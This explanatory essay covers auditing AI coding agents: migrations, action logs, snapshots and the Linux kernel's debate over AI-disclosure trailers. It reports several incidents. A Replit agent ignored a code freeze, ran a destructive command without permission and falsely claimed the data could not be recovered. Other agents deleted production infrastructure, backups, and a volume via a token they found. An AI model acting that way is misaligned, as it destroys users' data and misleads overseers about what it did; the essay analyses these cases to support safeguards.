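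heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes his screenshots of the agent's messages. In one, the agent reported that the database appeared empty. In another, it admitted running `npm run db:push` without permission because it had "panicked". A file in the project, `replit.md`, told the agent to show every proposed change first and to wait for explicit permission. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had also given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the rule and the warnings were only text for the model to read, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. When Lemkin tried another one on July 20, the agent broke it almost immediately.

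The database contained 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to heise, the app was a demo, but the data was real.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19, he posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. According to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, a rollback of the development environment included "any database changes". This presumably covered the live data, because the app used the same database for previews, testing and production.

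Much of this account depends on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and production, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would explain its wrong answer about the rollback. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

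### A column that a revert doesn't restore

A database keeps its data in tables, and its schema is the description of those tables and their columns. Developers often change the schema with a migration, a file of commands for the database to run. Suppose the bank project from the earlier examples has this table, called `accounts`:

| id | balance | email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | ana@example.com |
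| 2 | 900 | ben@example.com |

A user asks the agent to stop storing email addresses, and the agent writes a migration:

```
--- /dev/null
+++ b/migrations/0007_drop_email.sql
@@ -0,0 +1 @@
+ALTER TABLE accounts DROP COLUMN email;
```

A reviewer can read this and object while the table still has both addresses. When the agent runs the migration, the addresses disappear from the table but no file changes. Git shows the same diff whether the agent ran the migration on a test database, on the live one or not at all.

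If the team then reverts the commit, Git removes the migration file, but the addresses stay lost. A new migration with `ADD COLUMN email text` would recreate the column, but it would be empty. The diff contains only the column's name, because the addresses were never in any file that Git compared.

The agent could also send the same command straight to the database without writing a migration, which would leave no diff to review.

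The command in Lemkin's case was probably a third kind, a "push" command. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes push commands as making a database match the schema in the project's code and deleting any data that no longer fits. But `npm run` starts whatever command the project has stored under the given name, so the name `db:push` alone doesn't show exactly what happened.

Some small databases are files in the project folder. If Git tracks such a file, it can restore an earlier committed copy, but an ordinary diff shows only that a binary file changed.

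### What Codex records about a command

An action log is a time-ordered record of an agent's tool calls, including commands that change no file. Codex, for example, reports each command as an item, like the `fileChange` items it sends for edits. With the fields that OpenAI documents, the item for the migration might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "commandExecution",
  "id": "call_31",
  "command": "psql \"$DATABASE_URL\" -f migrations/0007_drop_email.sql",
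  "cwd": "/home/ana/bank",
  "status": "completed",
  "aggregatedOutput": "ALTER TABLE\n",
  "exitCode": 0,
  "durationMs": 84
}
```

The `psql` program sends commands to a PostgreSQL database, and `cwd` is the folder it ran in. The status has the same possible values as for a file edit. An exit code of 0 normally means success, but by default `psql` also returns 0 after running a file in which a statement failed. The output is more informative here, because PostgreSQL prints `ALTER TABLE` when it has changed a table.

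The command names the migration file but doesn't contain its text. To find out what the agent did to the database, an auditor has to combine the command with the file changes, and the easiest way is to group both by turn:

| Turn | User's request | File changes | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Stop storing email addresses" | Creates `0007_drop_email.sql` | None |
| 5 | "Check that the app still works" | None | Runs `0007_drop_email.sql`, exit code 0 |

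The turn diff for turn 5 is empty, although the addresses disappeared in that turn. The auditor sees the command there, looks back for the latest change to the file it names, and finds `DROP COLUMN email` in turn 4. The auditor can also see from the requests that the user had asked for a check in turn 5, not a change to the database.

Codex's approval requests and turn diffs identify their conversation and turn, and a client can request the stored history turn by turn. Codex returns summaries unless the client requests the full items, and even those may leave out some commands. A client that has to support audits should save each finished item as it arrives, with its turn and the time, because the documented fields include a duration but no time of day.

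An agent can reach a database through a tool on an outside server as well as through a shell command. Codex records the tool call as an `mcpToolCall`, with the tool's arguments and result. A user can also run a shell command during the agent's turn, so the log may include commands that the agent didn't start.

The log in the example also leaves out the most important detail, which is whether the agent changed the test data or the live data. It contains the name of the setting that holds the database's address, `$DATABASE_URL`, but not the address itself. The database's own log can show which data the agent changed, if somebody had turned that log on.

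A complete log could help someone find the right point in time to restore to, but the addresses would still have to come from a copy.

### The agent's confession

When Lemkin asked the Replit agent what it had done, it named the command, listed the instructions it had violated and, at his request, rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. The model wrote this confession afterwards in reply to questions, and parts of it were false. An action log, by contrast, comes from the harness, which records a command when it runs.

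Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but the claim that nobody could recover it was wrong. The agent's explanation is hard to assess because it said it ran the command that supposedly emptied the database after the database already appeared empty. This could be true if its first query failed or looked in the wrong place. But the records might also have been missing already, in which case an earlier command deleted them. A log of every query's output, in order, could distinguish these cases, but the news reports contain screenshots and no such log.

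The false claim about recovery could have been the most harmful mistake, because if Lemkin had believed it and started again, he would have lost data that was still recoverable. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements. It is safer to check the service's documentation or its list of backups, which don't depend on the model's answer.

### Keeping live data away from the agent

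According to Replit, every app now has a development database, which the agent can edit, and a production database, which it can't. If the agent runs a destructive command while building, it destroys test data. This separation would have prevented the July deletion as Masad described it, and it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction.

An agent's mistake can still reach the live data. When the user publishes the app, Replit compares the development and production schemas and applies the differences to production, including deleted columns, according to its documentation. So if the agent drops the `email` column from the development database and the user publishes the app, the customers' email addresses may disappear from production too.

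When Replit introduced the split, developers had to move such changes to production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Thom reports in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit later automated this step with a program called drizzle-kit. An ordinary program is more predictable here than a language model, but the manual step gave developers a reason to look at the migration. I think that before publishing, users should see which columns will be deleted and how many rows have data in each.

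Comparing schemas also raises the same problem as detecting renamed files. If `email` is missing from the new schema and `contact_email` has appeared, a program can't tell from the two schemas alone whether somebody renamed the column or deleted it and added another. If the program treats the change as a deletion, the addresses stored in `email` are lost.

### Snapshots of a database

A database snapshot is like a saved copy of a file. Neon, a database hosting company, says its snapshots capture both the schema and the data at one moment, and that users can restore them instantly. A snapshot taken just before the migration would contain both email addresses.

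Restoring a snapshot has the same disadvantage as rewinding a file that a colleague has since edited, but the loss is usually more serious. Suppose the team takes a snapshot at 9:00, the agent drops the column at 10:00 and somebody notices at noon. Restoring the snapshot brings back the addresses but removes three hours of deposits and withdrawals. Neon says databases need snapshots because, unlike code, they don't merge cleanly.

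A better repair is to restore the snapshot as a separate table or database and copy only the lost column. If the old table is available as `accounts_old`, and the team has added an empty `email` column to the current one, this command does it:

```
UPDATE accounts
SET email = accounts_old.email
FROM accounts_old
WHERE accounts.id = accounts_old.id;
```

The balances stay as they were at noon. Customers who opened accounts after 9:00 have no address in the snapshot, so somebody has to ask them for it again. This takes more work than a one-click restore, and the person doing it has to understand the data, which many users of a service like Replit may not.

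Replit's newer design takes snapshots of the agent's whole workspace. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez describe instant copies of the file system, versioned databases and isolated environments. Replit first built these tools for human developers to experiment and collaborate. They also suit agents because they can return the files and the database to an earlier state together. If only the files went back, the restored code might refer to an `email` column that the database no longer had.

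However, rolling back the development environment may no longer restore live data. It did in July 2025 because development and production shared one database. With separate databases, the production database needs its own snapshots.

### Two deletions in 2026

In a similar case in 2026, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed another site's live network, services and database, including years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from the duplicates the agent was supposed to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted it.

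Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent had run a command in Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases. Here too, the systems were not separate, because he had put his new site on the same infrastructure as the old one. Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware.

Terraform can print a plan of everything it is about to create or destroy, marked with plus and minus signs like a diff. A person who read that plan before the command ran could have seen the database in it. Grigorev wrote that he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish.

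Unlike in Lemkin's case, the agent deleted his recovery snapshots along with everything else. A snapshot is much less useful if the agent can delete it with the same permissions that let it delete the database.

In April 2026, another agent deleted a storage volume belonging to a customer of Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to delete the volume through Railway's API. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. The delay protects data even when an agent has more access than anyone intended, as long as someone notices the deletion in time.

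## The Linux kernel's rules on responsibility for AI-assisted patches

After a team has repaired the damage from an agent's edit, it may still want to know who is responsible. If the code is in Git, the first place to look is the commit that contains the edit. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued at length about what a commit should disclose about AI. In 2026 the project first required contributors to declare AI assistance, then dropped the requirement.

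### What a commit hash proves

Suppose Ana's agent makes the `withdraw` edit that adds logging and drops the balance check, and her colleague Ben adds it to the project. Git stores the commit roughly like this, with the identifiers shortened:

```
tree 8c1f02e
parent 5b07d3a
author Ana <ana@example.com> 1791190800 +0000
committer Ben <ben@example.com> 1791277200 +0000

Log each withdrawal
```

The `tree` line identifies the contents of all the project's files, and `parent` identifies the commit before this one. The author is the person credited with the change, and the committer is the person who created this commit. Kernel contributors send patches by email, so the author is usually the contributor and the committer is the maintainer who accepted the patch. The long numbers are dates in seconds since 1970.

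Git puts this text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short identifier, here `3f2a91c`. Changing a single character gives a different hash. Suppose somebody later alters an older commit so that the balance check seems never to have existed. The files in that commit are now different, so its `tree` line and its hash change. The next commit contains the old hash in its `parent` line, so that line and the commit's own hash have to change too, and so on up to the latest commit. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash before the alteration can detect it by comparing that hash with the current one.

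Someone can rewrite a history despite the hashes, and the rewritten history is still consistent in itself. To show that the recorded history is intact, the auditor therefore needs a hash from somewhere else, such as a colleague's copy of the project.

An intact Git history can still contain a false author name, because Git takes the name from a setting that anyone can change. An agent on Ana's computer normally commits under her name, so the author line is the same whether she or the agent wrote the edit.

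A signed commit is harder to fake. The signer's computer adds a signature made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to Ana's key signed that exact commit, but not that Ana wrote or read the code. If her agent can use the key, the agent could have signed the commit while she was away.

To find the commit behind a particular line, developers use `git blame`, which shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. For the end of the new `withdraw`, the output might be, in shortened form:

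```
91be04d (Ben 2025-03-02 4)     balance = balance - amount
3f2a91c (Ana 2026-10-05 5)     log(amount)
91be04d (Ben 2025-03-02 6)     return balance
```

The deleted check has no line here, so an auditor who relies on `git blame` would find Ana's harmless addition and miss her agent's deletion. `git log -S "insufficient funds"` would find the deletion because it lists the commits that changed how often that text occurs, but the auditor has to know what to search for.

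### Who may sign off a patch

A Git commit message can end with labelled lines called trailers. Every kernel patch needs a `Signed-off-by` trailer, with which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The kernel project introduced the DCO in 2004, when the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained code it owned. The signer certifies one of three things: that they wrote all or part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from somebody who certified the same and haven't changed it. The signer also agrees that the project will keep a public record of the contribution.

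The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) covers the right to submit code, but not whether the code works. For AI-assisted patches, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires the person who submits the patch to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. It forbids agents to add `Signed-off-by`, since only humans can legally certify the DCO.

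The same document introduced a second trailer, `Assisted-by`, to name the agent, the model version and any specialized analysis tools. Its example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where the last two words name programs that look for faults in C code. Contributors didn't have to list ordinary tools such as compilers and editors.

By September 2026, the Linux kernel documentation asked only for the word "LLM" (large language model) in place of the names. If the bank project had followed the rules of that month, the message for Ana's commit could have ended like this:

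```
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.com>
Reviewed-by: Carla <carla@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Ben <ben@example.com>
```

Ana submitted the patch with the help of a model, Carla reviewed it, and Ben accepted it and passed it on. These lines name three people an auditor can ask about the missing balance check, which is more than many projects record. But Git doesn't check any of the lines, so the commit would have been just as valid if Ana had left out the first one.

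### Why the kernel asked for a label

LWN, a Linux news site, reported in August 2025 that the kernel developer Sasha Levin had first tried using the `Co-developed-by` trailer, which the kernel otherwise uses for human co-authors, to disclose his use of a model. David Hildenbrand, another developer, thought a new tag such as `Assisted-by` would be more appropriate. Many developers also worried that somebody might later claim copyright in code that a model had produced, and that the kernel could face another lawsuit like SCO's.

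One of Levin's own patches became an argument for labels. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews, a model wrote the whole patch, including its description, and Levin submitted it for version 6.15 without saying so. The code worked but slowed the kernel in some way, even though people had reviewed and tested it. Torvalds, who created Linux and leads the project, admitted that the patch wasn't properly reviewed, partly because it had no label.

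The kernel's maintainers discussed AI-assisted patches at their 2025 summit. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) sums up their consensus as human accountability for every patch, no purely machine-generated submissions and disclosure of tools. Levin promised to document this consensus, without committing to enforce it, and wrote the policy (Levin, 2025) that appeared with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

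### The case against the tag

Some maintainers disliked the tag from the start. In February 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, labelled a patch `Assisted-by: gkh_clanker_2000`, apparently his own name for his bot. Kicinski (2026), in *[PATCH net] nfc* replied that this proved the tag was "nonsense", since such names can't help anyone study the problems of AI coding tools across the kernel. He also said that developers at many companies use a range of AI tools, which change too fast for a tag to capture, and asked whether he could strip the tags from Kroah-Hartman's patches.

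Others objected to naming products. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the label to "LLM", so that reviewers would still know to be careful. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, forwarded a revised version of the proposal. The stated reason for the change was that model names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. Although Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation, he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that an agent could easily learn to write a more informative label, such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

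Layton (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation* wanted to remove the tag altogether. He called the data "flawed at best" and said it wasn't clear why the project was collecting it. Kroah-Hartman replied that maintainers want to know whether a contributor used a model, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintains.

In the discussion of Brauner's proposal, a developer who automatically removes the tags from networking patches raised the most damaging objection. The developer wrote that the patches most in need of a label come from inexperienced people who simply trust a model's output, but that these people tend to leave the label out because they are ashamed or want full credit. If so, a maintainer who reads labelled patches more closely will spend the extra time on the more conscientious contributors and give them a reason to stop using the label.

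A missing tag was weak evidence that a patch had been written without AI. Another message in that discussion counted 706 tagged commits in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives LWN's count for Linux 7.3 up to the seventh release candidate: 1,884 of 18,533 changesets, or about 10%. If all of these tags were accurate and 20% of all patches were AI-assisted, then about 11% of the untagged patches were AI-assisted. If 90% of all patches were AI-assisted, the share among untagged patches rises to about 89%. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use models. His guess is about people, not patches, but if it is even roughly right, an untagged patch could easily be AI-assisted.

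### The summit of October 2026

About 30 maintainers met in Prague on October 8, 2026, and agreed to drop the tag. LinuxStans reports that Corbet had told them to either enforce the rule or remove it. Few maintainers had been asking contributors about AI, and some contributors had never read the rule. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI tools and that a mandatory tag might scare them away from the tools entirely. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal.

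Laurent Pinchart objected to removing the tag without another way of requiring disclosure. He argued that a policy makes the project's expectations clear, which is useful even if some people cheat. The kernel has always had contributors who ignore its rules and has always rejected their work. He also feared that without a rule, submitters would resist when a maintainer asked about AI.

Torvalds answered that by the same logic, the project should forbid compilers, because anyone who can't write the kernel in assembler doesn't really understand the machine. He wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing," and in his view the tools they use have little to do with that.

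The comparison with compilers seems weak. A compiler translates what a programmer has written, whereas the agent in the `withdraw` example removed a check nobody had asked it to remove. But Torvalds's main point doesn't depend on the comparison. If Ana doesn't understand her patch, it is a bad submission with or without a label. However, a maintainer can't tell from a diff whether she understands it. Torvalds advised giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. LWN counted nearly 800 first-time contributors in Linux 7.3, so maintainers will have to make that judgement about many strangers.

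Some evidence supports Pinchart. A study by Chen and others, which Rahman and colleagues cite, found more disclosure of AI use in projects with explicit AI policies. Those projects may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the policies increased disclosure. The kernel also had a policy for months while about 10% of its patches were tagged.

Review by models may also make a label less necessary. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), Kicinski said in August that the project had secured a budget for reviews by Meta's models, and that several frontier models examine each patch. If every patch gets the same close examination, the tag is no longer needed to request it. Hackaday adds that the models write and edit commit messages, so an auditor can't assume the message is a person's own account of the change.

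### What remains of the policy

The current Linux kernel documentation no longer has a section on attribution. It still forbids agents from signing off on patches and makes the human submitter responsible for everything in the patch. When an agent finds a bug, it must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and must state what it couldn't build or test. The agent must never send anything itself, so a person has to decide whether to send the patch.

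Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes LWN's report that the summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Torvalds did something similar in the description of a series that appeared that week, writing that Claude Code had produced the code, the tests, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. That description gives maintainers far more information than `Assisted-by: LLM`.

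Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many servers, has made the same separation. Its policy requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids trailers that attribute work to a model, according to an LWN description quoted in the kernel discussion.

The reviewer gets the information either way, but a cover letter is not part of the commits it introduces, so somebody who traces a bug to one of those commits years later may find no mention of AI in its message. Kernel commits often have a trailer that identifies the original email, as both Levin's and Brauner's do, so an auditor can look it up in the public archive and search the thread for the cover letter. That is practical for one suspicious commit but slow for anyone comparing the bugs in thousands of AI-assisted patches with those in other patches.

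LPAR, a critic of the decision, expects that nobody will be able to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect. This is partly right, but people usually couldn't tell before either, because only a tenth of the patches carried the tag. LPAR also argues that US copyright law doesn't protect AI-generated text, so nobody can enforce Linux's licence if nobody knows which parts are AI-generated. That goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of handwritten code, and the tag never showed which lines of a patch came from a model.

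### Linking single lines to a conversation

Agent Trace, a format that Cursor proposed in 2026, is more detailed than a trailer because it links ranges of lines to the models and conversations that produced them. For the `withdraw` edit, a record could link line 5, `log(amount)`, to the model and the conversation in which Ana asked for logging. An auditor could then compare her request with the resulting code, which a trailer doesn't allow.

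However, like `git blame`, this kind of record would not show the deleted balance check. The auditor would find the deletion only by following the link and reading the conversation, or by comparing the two versions of the file.

Squashing commits can also break the link between a line and its origin. Suppose the agent adds the logging in one commit, Ana corrects the log's wording by hand in the next, and the team squashes the two into a single new commit, as many teams do. `git blame` then shows the same commit for the agent's lines and Ana's, and an `Assisted-by` trailer on that commit would cover her work too. A line-level record that refers to the old commit by its hash now points to a commit outside the project's main history, and a tool has to connect it to the new one.

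If somebody runs a formatter over `account.py`, `git blame` attributes every line the formatter changed to the formatting commit. Git can ignore changes in spacing or skip commits that the user lists, but somebody has to know which commits to list. A record that refers to line 5 also becomes wrong as soon as the formatter adds a line above it. To find the right line, a program has to start from the version the record describes and trace the line forward through later changes.

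Copying is the hardest case. If Ben copies the agent's function into another file, `git blame` names Ben by default. An option makes Git search for the original, but the search is slower and can't cover other projects. The record for the old file doesn't cover the new one, so a program would have to recognize the copied text, which a few renamed variables might prevent.

### Whom reviewers expect to answer for the code

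Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they treat pull requests that seem to be largely the work of an AI. They advertised on LinkedIn and looked for participants among reviewers in the AIDev projects and developers of other open-source projects, for whom they had found 3,873 public email addresses. About 78% of the participants had reviewed at least ten such pull requests. Participants rated how willing they would be to proceed without further explanation for eight kinds of change, such as documentation and security-sensitive code. They rated each kind once for a person's pull request and once for an AI's, assuming both times that the automatic checks had passed.

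The participants' willingness to review AI-written work depended on whether somebody had limited its scope, explained the reasons for it, tested it beyond the automatic checks and responded to questions. They also wanted an identifiable person to maintain the code after it was merged. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply the explanation and testing, which the researchers call "reviewability debt".

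Reviewers expect a human contributor to answer for the agent's work, much as the kernel's rules require. They have practical reasons, since 90.8% said AI-written pull requests had changed what they expect from communication with the author, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review. A label alone would not help them much. If Ana's patch carried `Assisted-by: LLM`, Ben would know that a model was involved, but he would still need Ana to explain why the balance check is gone.

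Respondents described what they would do, and reviewers may act differently when they have forty pull requests waiting. The sample is also far from random. The survey received 261 responses, a response rate below 7% if the researchers wrote to every address they found. The people who answered may care more about the subject than most.

Project policies show a similar preference for human involvement over disclosure. A study by Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

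### A declared label and a verified one

An auditor can check a commit's hash, its signature and whether a reproducer triggers the bug. But `Assisted-by` is only a declaration, and so is `Signed-off-by` as evidence that the submitter reviewed the code. If a sign-off is false, the project can question the person it names and refuse their later patches. Omitting an `Assisted-by` line usually had no consequences, because nobody could prove that it should have been there.

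At the summit, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said the tag would help him decide which contributors to spend time helping. It would be no easier to verify than `Assisted-by`, and contributors would have more to gain from using it falsely.

A harness could produce stronger evidence. Codex already records each edit as it happens. If a harness also signed these records with a key that neither the user nor the agent could access, and included hashes of the file before and after each edit, an auditor could match them to a commit. For `withdraw`, the auditor could then show that the agent's patch removed the balance check and that Ana didn't do it by hand afterwards. This would work only for tools whose makers adopted it, and it could prove only that an agent had made an edit. Ana could still paste a function from a chat window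 into the file herself, and no signed record would connect that function to a model.
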